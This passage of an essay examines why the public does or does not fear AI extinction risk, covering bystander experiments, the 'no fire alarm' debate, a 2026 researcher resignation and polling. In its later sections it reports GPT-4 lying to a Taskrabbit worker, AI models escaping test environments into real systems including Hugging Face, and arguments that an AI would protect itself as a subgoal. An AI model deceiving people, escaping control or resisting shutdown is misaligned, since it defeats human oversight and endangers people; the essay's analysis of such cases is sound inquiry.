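Slovic's research is hard to use as an explanation for public calm. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and driving, describes AI as typically new and hard to control, qualities that Slovic's theory associates with higher perceived risk. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, states that people find events high in dread and unfamiliarity very threatening. Superintelligence seems to be an extreme case of both, so the theory appears to predict that people will be terrified of it.

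Many people do say they are afraid (53% in the YouGov poll), so they may be less calm than their behaviour suggests. But anyone who thinks a 50% chance of destruction is realistic has reason to be more than somewhat concerned, and AI still ranks low when pollsters ask people which issues matter most to them.

A simpler explanation is that Slovic mostly studied hazards that already existed. People can agree that a vampire would be fatal and uncontrollable without being afraid, because they don't expect to meet one. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or centuries away could give it the highest score on every dread scale and feel no fear. This explanation requires no bias, and it probably accounts for much of the calm among people who have heard the argument and rejected it.

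When people who do find the danger believable hear "AI", they may think of the chatbot that helped with a cover letter that morning and judge superintelligence by how they feel about that chatbot. The Italian results fit this only in part, because the workers rated generative AI as fairly safe but also called its risks unfamiliar. If contact with chatbots reassures people, it does so without making them feel that they understand the dangers. A trial could test whether it reassures them by giving a chatbot to randomly chosen people who had never used one and asking them about extinction a few months later. Comparing users with non-users would not show this, because people who fear AI may avoid it.

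In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Joe Wiggins (2026), who writes about investors' behaviour, argues that the risk feels less frightening because it is abstract. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power that gives the world cheap energy but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would refuse it. The word "nuclear" brings to mind bombs and meltdowns, while many people think of AI only as a convenience. He expects that quoting probabilities will do little to change how people feel about AI, but that a long power cut or a serious data breach caused by AI could change it a great deal.

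His comparison does not isolate the effect of the images, because he asks readers to take the 10% as given, whereas people who hear the same figure about AI can doubt it. A fairer test would give people the same probability for both technologies, from equally credible experts, and see whether they still opposed the nuclear one more.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found existential risk to be the weakest theme. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and that they can't relate the end of humanity to their own lives. Either explanation could be true, but people may also not have believed the message. The DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, describes three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about present problems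 such as job losses and discrimination than about threats to humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings. Discrimination is less dreadful than extinction on every one of Slovic's scales, so dread alone cannot explain what concerned them. They may have thought discrimination more likely because it is already happening.

Distance in time could also reduce fear, since a danger expected in 2060 gives people little reason to worry today. This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the theory it is meant to defend, because Slovic counted delayed harm as part of unfamiliarity, which should make a hazard seem more threatening. That may be right for slow poisons and radiation, because the victim has already been exposed and can only wait. With superintelligence, the exposure itself lies in the future, and people may feel that somebody still has time to prevent it.

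## Taking cues about danger from other people

People seldom judge a danger entirely for themselves. A driver who sees the cars ahead braking slows down before she knows why. This is usually sensible, because the other drivers may have noticed something she missed. If three people judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right 74% of the time.

That improvement disappears if they copy one another. If two of the three follow the third, the group is right only two times in three, even though all three agree. Copying is especially tempting with advanced AI, because few people can assess the technical arguments, but nearly everyone can see whether friends, colleagues and leaders look worried.

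### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known experiment on how taking cues about danger from other people can go wrong. Students at Columbia University came for an interview about life at a city university. While they filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, smoke began to pour through a wall vent. The researchers waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it, by which time the smoke made it hard to see.

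| Who was in the room | Number tested | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 students | 75% |
| Three students | 8 groups | Someone in 38% of groups |
| One student and two confederates who stayed calm | 10 students | 10% |

If students in groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as students alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The samples were small (the 10% is a single student), but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

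The students who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two, from different groups, suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

### Why people in groups do nothing

Latané and Darley thought several things could keep a group from acting. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person mistakes the others' outward calm for a sign that nothing is wrong. All three students may be uneasy about the smoke, but each sees the other two looking calm while they also try to work out what it means, and concludes that there is no need to worry.

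Diffusion of responsibility can stop people from acting even when they are sure that something is wrong. In another experiment from 1968, Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms, where they heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see one another, so calm faces could not have misled them. Many of those who did nothing were visibly upset, but each could suppose that somebody else had already gone for help.

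People may also hold back for fear of embarrassment. Someone who runs out shouting about a fire that turns out to be steam will look foolish to anyone watching. In 1976 Latané and Darley used cameras and screens to control whether participants could see another bystander and whether that bystander could see them. People helped least when both could see each other, which suggests that misreading others and fearing their judgement each make people less likely to help.

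All of these could affect how people respond to AI. An office worker who reads about extinction but never hears her colleagues mention it may assume they have looked into it and found nothing, and her own silence may give them the same impression. Someone else may be convinced of the danger but assume that governments are dealing with it. A politician may keep quiet for fear of sounding like a character in a film. Publishing what people privately think would help the office worker, but it would do little for the person relying on governments.

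Research on climate change suggests that people can misjudge public opinion about a danger. In a 2022 study, Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but that people estimated that only about 40% did. Pollsters could look for the same gap on AI by asking people how worried they are and how worried they think others are.

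### Bystanders outside the laboratory

Later research has made the classic result look less general. In a 2011 review that combined decades of experiments with more than 7,700 participants, Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these more quickly and because other bystanders can help them deal with the danger.

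Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined security camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. Someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present. This conflicts less with the laboratory results than it may seem to, because each person in a larger crowd can be less likely to act even as the chance that someone acts rises.

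A street fight is also unmistakable, whereas AI risk is ambiguous, as the smoke was. But the students had only six minutes among strangers to react to the smoke, while people have years to read about AI and argue about it with their friends. The experiments therefore support the claim that people can stay calm because others look calm, but we can't infer from them how much of the calm about AI comes from this.

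### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion from the smoke experiment. Artificial general intelligence is roughly another name for advanced AI. He started from the claim that people hesitate in an emergency because they worry about looking foolish if others see it differently, not because they doubt that there is a fire.

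His second premise is that a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that he cannot recall one that turned out to be real. People walk out anyway, because each of them knows that everyone else has heard it too.

He then argued that no event will do this for AI in time, because researchers have no agreed sign that AGI is close. He described asking a conference panel, whose members expected slow progress, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One answer involved a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on that test jumped unexpectedly a few months later, but not enough to prove the panellist wrong.

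Even inventors may not see an invention coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concluded that people have to act without an alarm. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, quotes his warning that those who don't will wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

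The premise that there is no agreed sign of imminent AGI has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once expected to show that AGI was imminent, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI has since done all of these, but most people have not concluded that AGI is imminent. The page suggests that a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed beforehand on what it would mean. They had not agreed when AI reached that standard in 2025.

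The stories about Wright and Fermi are weaker support, because Yudkowsky chose people who succeeded soon after doubting themselves. Other insiders, such as Herbert Simon, have expected a breakthrough far too early. The argument also doesn't establish that the danger is real, since people would stay calm if there were none.

### Katja Grace's reply

In her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms*, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace disputed Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work and how much the smoke experiment supports it. She argued that people can come to act on a danger without any single event that makes concern acceptable.

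Fire alarms do more than save people from embarrassment. They wake sleeping people and warn those on the fourth floor about a fire on the first. Most people have also practised leaving when the bell sounds, and may get into trouble if they stay. A person alone in a building will usually leave too, even though nobody is there to think her foolish. People leave even during drills, when they know there is no fire, so they can't be responding to evidence of one. Yudkowsky can cite this in his favour, but habit and obedience explain it just as well.

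The smoke experiment is also poor evidence for his first premise. If the students had been sure there was a fire but were too embarrassed to say so, they would probably have admitted it afterwards, when the risk of embarrassment had passed. Instead, they said they had thought the smoke was harmless. They may have been making excuses, but if they were sincere, the others' calm had changed what they believed. People in that position need better evidence, or a more accurate idea of what others think, more than they need permission to react.

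In over a third of the groups, someone reported the smoke without an alarm. Concern about other dangers has often built up gradually. Worry about climate change, for example, grew over decades of scientific reports, heatwaves and protests, and each person who spoke up made it a little easier for the next. Public feeling about AI has already shifted once without a disaster. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following summer, and was still 52% in June 2026.

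A gradual rise in public concern is enough only if the danger also grows gradually. Yudkowsky worries that AI could go from unimpressive to uncontrollable faster than public opinion changes, and Grace's examples cannot rule that out.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers carry on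 despite seeing the hazards because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why such researchers carry on, since they already see the danger and believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

The next day Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also do safety research there, backed the account. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

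Earlier warnings had spread much less than Coxon's. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared three resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development.

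Coxon's argument was not new, so the difference probably came from the circumstances. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March, partly because of electricity bills. The AI newsletter Interconnects, whose author thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had since dried out. The newsletter also cites some organised publicity. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

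Part of the reaction may have been what economists call an information cascade, in which people copy earlier judgements and stop using their own. Suppose people decide one after another whether there is a danger, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three. If the first two say there is, a third whose own hint points to safety should still side with them, because two hints outweigh one. The same is true for everyone who follows. If there is no danger, the first two hints have a 1 in 9 chance of both being wrong, and those two mistakes may then lead a thousand people to conclude that there is one.

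A cascade can produce false calm in the same way. If people were mostly copying each other in both cases, the years when most of them ignored such warnings are no better evidence than the week when they shared one. Lichtenberg similarly points out that the post's enormous audience does not make Coxon's claim more credible than Sharma's.

Coxon's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. He left two months before he would have received any of his equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he was not trying to raise the value of his shares and probably meant what he said. He could still be wrong. Hubinger's agreement adds less than an independent assessment would, because the two worked at the same company and had heard many of the same arguments.

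### What the polls measured

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the following weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults surveyed were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

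Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so the 73% total may include people who think extinction is very unlikely. Asked in the same poll which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

A high level of public concern after a warning is also hard to interpret unless pollsters asked the same question beforehand. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, YouGov found that 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported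 that the figure had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024.

The 2026 results are in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The table shows them alongside a question that Quinnipiac asked in March and September.

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |
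| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, all adults | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |

Liberals became much more worried about extinction over three years, so the change could have many causes besides the events of one week in September. The Quinnipiac comparison covers a much shorter period and shows no rise. The increase had come earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure was already 11 points higher than the previous April's. But a question about daily life could easily miss a new fear of extinction.

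Views on the pace of AI hardly moved either. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought it was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The pollsters worded the question differently, and Pew offered a "not sure" option that 16% chose, so these figures could hide a small change.

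Even a clear jump between August and October would not have shown that Coxon caused it. The escaped models, the data centres and an election campaign were also in the news, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had experienced all of that but missed the warnings. Comparing people who had read his post with people who hadn't would not help either, since those already worried were probably more likely to read it. If a pollster happened to be interviewing people from, say, 5 to 12 September, researchers could better isolate the post's effect by comparing answers from before and after it, because little else would have changed in between.

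### Whether September was an alarm

The warnings made it much less embarrassing to say that AI might kill everyone, which is part of what Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm does. The head of alignment science at a leading company had given this warning in public and kept his job, and a Republican senator had agreed that it was frightening. Axios observed that people outside the labs increasingly heard such statements as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment.

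Everyone who hears a fire alarm knows what to do, and knows that the others know. But in September people disagreed about whether there was an emergency, and many took Hubinger's post for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Those who did see an emergency disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted a treaty, some a ban on superintelligence, and some only better testing. The polls covered people's own worries but not their beliefs about other people's, so they cannot settle whether concern became common knowledge.

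Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore held, but partly because it is hard to disprove. He meant an alarm that would come in time and that nearly everyone would recognise, so a defender can say that any lesser event doesn't count.

### Concern that people raise themselves

Polls that mention extinction may also create some of the concern they record. The think tank Rethink Priorities avoided this by asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The poll ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. After adjusting the answers to match the population, the think tank estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and only 9% AI.

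In 2023, YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list, and about 17% picked AI or robots. Nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have averaged about two, so most causes should have scored higher in the open survey. Climate change did (58%, against 38% from the list), but AI scored about half as much as it had in YouGov's survey.

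Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may leave it out for fear of looking silly. The first explanation is more likely, because people typed their answers into an anonymous online form. They could still have felt embarrassed, since Byrnes's Approval Reward would make people care about an imagined reader too. Either way, people who see AI on a list learn that it is an acceptable answer, much as people who hear a fire alarm learn that it is acceptable to leave the building.

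The British survey is now out of date, and the share would probably be higher after September 2026. The closest recent American evidence is about voters' priorities instead. In a poll of 3,008 voters that the online magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Party and leaders

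Americans also take cues from their political party. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told them which party supported it. They mostly sided with their own party, whichever policy they saw, but believed they had judged the policy on its merits.

Concern about AI was not obviously partisan until recently. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern in data from October 2025. In a poll around the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). By late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, Ortutay and Sanders reported. Different question wording might explain some of the change, but it is hard to see why it would affect mainly Republicans.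 In another September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

People following their leaders may be only part of the explanation, because Democrats and Republicans had begun to change their views before the warnings. President Trump, a Republican, opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, while Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a shift along party lines between late 2024 and August 2026. At the start of that period, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. A Democrat was president then, so people's trust in AI may partly reflect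 who is in charge of it.

Values could also explain some of the gap. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to grow the economy and compete with other countries, and people with those priorities have more to lose from a slowdown. The parties still agreed on a good deal, including that the government should keep AI under human control, which most people in both wanted.

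Republicans who look to their leaders for guidance get mixed signals, since Cruz called the risk frightening and Trump resisted slowing down. Some AI company leaders also send mixed signals by asking for a slowdown while continuing to build more powerful systems. An onlooker could conclude that they don't believe their own warnings, or that they are all afraid to stop first. In any case, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

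An experiment could measure how much people's judgment of AI danger depends on who warns them. Researchers would show everyone the same warning, attribute it at random to Ted Cruz, Bernie Sanders, a company's chief executive or nobody, and then ask how likely the danger was. If Republicans rated the danger much more likely when the warning came from Cruz than from Sanders, and Democrats did the reverse, both groups would be judging the source as well as the evidence.

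## Biases that could make the risk look larger than it is

After Coxon's resignation, several critics argued that the frightened people were the ones whose beliefs needed a psychological explanation. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

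The biases that critics suspect could all affect the same person. Someone who grew up with stories of rebellious robots might read that an AI has "escaped", hear the same warning from people she admires, and perhaps take a job trying to prevent an AI disaster. Each of these could raise her estimate of the danger.

This explanation of why people are afraid is separate from the critics' factual claims about AI, and evidence about human fears cannot settle whether those claims are true. Pinker claims that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, no machine can become all-powerful just by thinking harder. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that the danger does not require omniscience. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than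 GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. He added that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would get past simple arithmetic errors, and that GPT-4 then got past them.

### Seeing agents where there are none

Barrett's argument about bushes and predators depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose running from a harmless bush wastes one unit of effort, and staying near a real predator is 1,000 times worse. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above about 0.1%. A person who follows this rule will usually run from nothing, but the rule is still a good one. If evolution gave people a similar tendency, they might mistake a software fault for the work of a purposeful creature.

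The evidence that danger makes people see more agents is weak. In six experiments published in 2019, David Maij and colleagues tried to frighten 245 people with threatening pictures, horror music or virtual reality. The participants did not become more likely to detect agents or intentions that weren't there. Heider and Simmel's students saw people in moving triangles without being frightened, so people do find agents easily, but fear may have little to do with it. Weighing the harm of an attack against the effort of running also justifies only the running, because a walker can avoid a bush while thinking it is almost certainly empty.

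Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as autonomous made participants see it as slightly more harmful. This doesn't show that people over-detect agency, because the participants were told that the AI acted for itself and didn't have to infer it. Inferring agency is also harder to call an error with today's AI agents, which do choose their own steps towards a goal.

The wording of news reports may encourage people to see more agency in AI than it has. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complains that journalists described the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face as having "gone rogue", like a serial killer. He also cites the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who criticised a report that OpenAI commissioned on the break-in for calling the AI agents "coordinators" and "recruiters" but not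 describing the company as an investigator with its own norms and ethics. Ball objects that such language shifts responsibility from the company to the software. Researchers could test whether it also raises fear by giving people two accounts of the same incident, one with words like "escaped" and one without, and asking how likely AI is to cause extinction.

### Ambition and the will to survive

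Critics also accuse people who worry about AI of projecting their own drives onto machines. Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Nick Bostrom imagined a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Erik Larson argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) that this story reveals less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears.

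The fullest version of this critique is Amanda Gefter's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). It opens with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television, in which GPT-4 hired a human through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter calls Harari's version "wildly misleading" because it leaves out how the researchers guided the model, though Quanta later corrected its own description of that guidance. Harari exaggerated the model's independence, but the model did produce the lie. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, when the model was prompted to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

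Gefter claims that today's AI systems show no evidence of having their own goals or a will to survive. She draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that a system can care about existing only if its existence depends on what it does. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself from what it takes in and dies if it fails, so things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. A chatbot's words have no effect on whether it continues to exist. Di Paolo imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it rests. Such a robot might ask to put off a job until tomorrow. Gefter concludes that a machine with real autonomy would make a poor servant, and that companies tell frightening stories about AI because they think this makes their products look powerful.

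She also uses this theory against Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, who argues that an AI would protect itself as a subgoal because it has to exist to finish its task. Di Paolo holds that self-preservation has to be the core goal. But Hinton's argument doesn't require the AI to care about existing, even if Di Paolo is right about what such caring takes. A chess program protects its queen without caring about it, because losing the queen makes winning less likely. An AI that could include the computers it runs on in its plans might protect itself for the same reason.

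Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* similarly objected that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence. This argument for why an AI would seek resources assumes that the AI plans, not that it feels lust or pride. Arepo (2026), however, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the concept is too vague to have predicted much, and that its best interpretation describes the behaviour of real AI systems badly.

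Safety tests and incidents provide some evidence, but people interpret it differently. According to Ball, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the Hugging Face break-in to poor security. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. These lapses explain how the model got out, but not why it used a route nobody meant it to take. Training that rewards finishing the task could explain that, even if the model had no wish for freedom.

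Mitchell told Gefter that if such systems have access to your bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". An AI without a will to live could therefore still be dangerous, although a system acting out a role might be easier to stop than one that pursued a goal consistently.

The critique's psychological claim, that believers reached their view by projecting human feelings onto machines, remains mostly conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly reject the idea of resentful machines, but people can project without realising it. A researcher could test the claim by measuring how readily people attribute human feelings to objects, and whether those who do so more also give higher estimates of extinction risk.

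### Stories about the end of the world

People told stories about the end of the world long before there were computers. Modern hopes for technology can also resemble religious ones. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which machines extend the life of the body and free the mind from it. Rebellious machines are also an old idea. Pauketat and colleagues note that the word "robot" first appeared in a play in which robots rise up against humanity. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that warnings like Coxon's always get huge coverage because they tap into "our very primal fears".

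Nearly a third of the 1,409 American adults surveyed by Matthew Billet and colleagues believed the world would end in their lifetime (UBC Psychology, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*). Each participant also judged one of five kinds of global risk, assigned at random, including a technological kind that covered unregulated AI (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw their assigned risk as more severe. The link held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

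These results could equally mean that people who already expect an apocalypse come to see AI as part of it, or that people who conclude AI or nuclear war is very dangerous then expect the end to be near. Apocalyptic belief also doesn't always lead to alarm, since people who expected a divine force to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent disaster.

A fear can follow an ancient pattern and still be justified. Nuclear war resembles the fire and judgement of religious prophecy, but nuclear weapons really can destroy cities. The resemblance may explain why a warning spreads so easily, but whether the warning is true depends on the technology.

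### Repetition and vivid detail

Hearing a claim repeatedly can make it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true, on three occasions two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false. Ratings of new statements did not rise. Repetition has less effect on absurd claims. A 2018 study found that it did not make people more likely to believe that the Earth is a perfect square, though a later study found a small effect even on such claims.

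Warnings about AI often repeat one another. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) describes how Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave a speech to the European Parliament that repeated a statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI". Someone who heard the statement from the nonprofit, from a scientist who signed it and from von der Leyen might count it as three sources.

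Roy-Stang and Davies cite evidence that people underestimate how much repetition affects them, but its effect on beliefs about AI is only their prediction. Polls give that prediction little support so far. In YouGov's surveys, concern that AI would end humanity fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the warnings continued. This is weak evidence against the effect because nobody measured how many warnings the respondents had heard.

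Vivid scenarios may also raise estimates. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with a scenario from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones hunt down the survivors. Such a scenario may seem more likely because of the conjunction fallacy, but picturing an event may be enough to have that effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

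Alexander's estimate covers every way that AI could cause extinction, so finding the scenario's spray and drones ridiculous does not refute it. To measure the effect of detail, researchers could give one group the full scenario and another a plain summary of its argument, then ask both groups how likely extinction is. They should run the same test with a detailed story in which everything turns out well.

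### Fear that ignores low probability

When an outcome is frightening enough, people may react to it without considering how unlikely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median answers:

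| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The chance was 99 times higher in the second row, but people offered only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. Fear may not be the whole reason. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply $20 by a probability, but have no obvious number to multiply for a shock.

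If people treat extinction like the shock, a 10% chance and a 0.1% chance could alarm them almost equally. Ball describes a BBC interview in which Hinton called Hubinger's figure of more than 10% "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Nobody knows how she would have responded to a much smaller number.

Critics also object to the numbers themselves. Ball thinks Hubinger's estimate seems "plucked out of thin air", and *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. If so, a listener has little reason to trust Hubinger's 10%, but no more reason to trust a figure near zero. The charge of probability neglect applies only if the true chance is low, and the two sides disagree about whether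 it is.

A survey of Americans by Coleman and colleagues is evidence against widespread probability neglect. Respondents typically said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the top priority, and people who ignored probability would be unlikely to set such a high threshold. But respondents were asked about probability directly, which may have made them consider it more than they would when watching the news. A better test would be to tell different groups that the chance is 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%, then compare how concerned they are.

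### Inside the community that worries

Most people who work on existential risk from AI chose to do so because they already thought it was serious. This helps explain why those at the February 2026 summit gave much higher estimates of the risk than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field. Because people selected themselves into the field, their agreement is weak evidence, but they could still have been right when they joined, just as epidemiologists can be right to worry about epidemics more than most people do.

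People who join a group may reinforce one another's views. In 2005 David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss subjects including a climate treaty, each group drawn from a single city. Afterward, the liberals had mostly become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Discussion could similarly make people at an AI safety conference more worried, or make employees more dismissive at a company where everyone already thinks the danger is silly.

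*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned that its members might come to think too much alike. Steven Pinker was much harsher in 2023, accusing the community of a "bad epistemic habit" of building long chains of abstract reasoning from dubious assumptions (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023).

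Neither the ethnography nor Pinker's criticism measures how far reinforcement has moved anyone's estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median fell during four months of discussion, which is slight evidence against a large effect. But the experts spent part of that time arguing with superforecasters, and many dropped out, so the tournament was a poor test of what happens when worried people talk only to one another.

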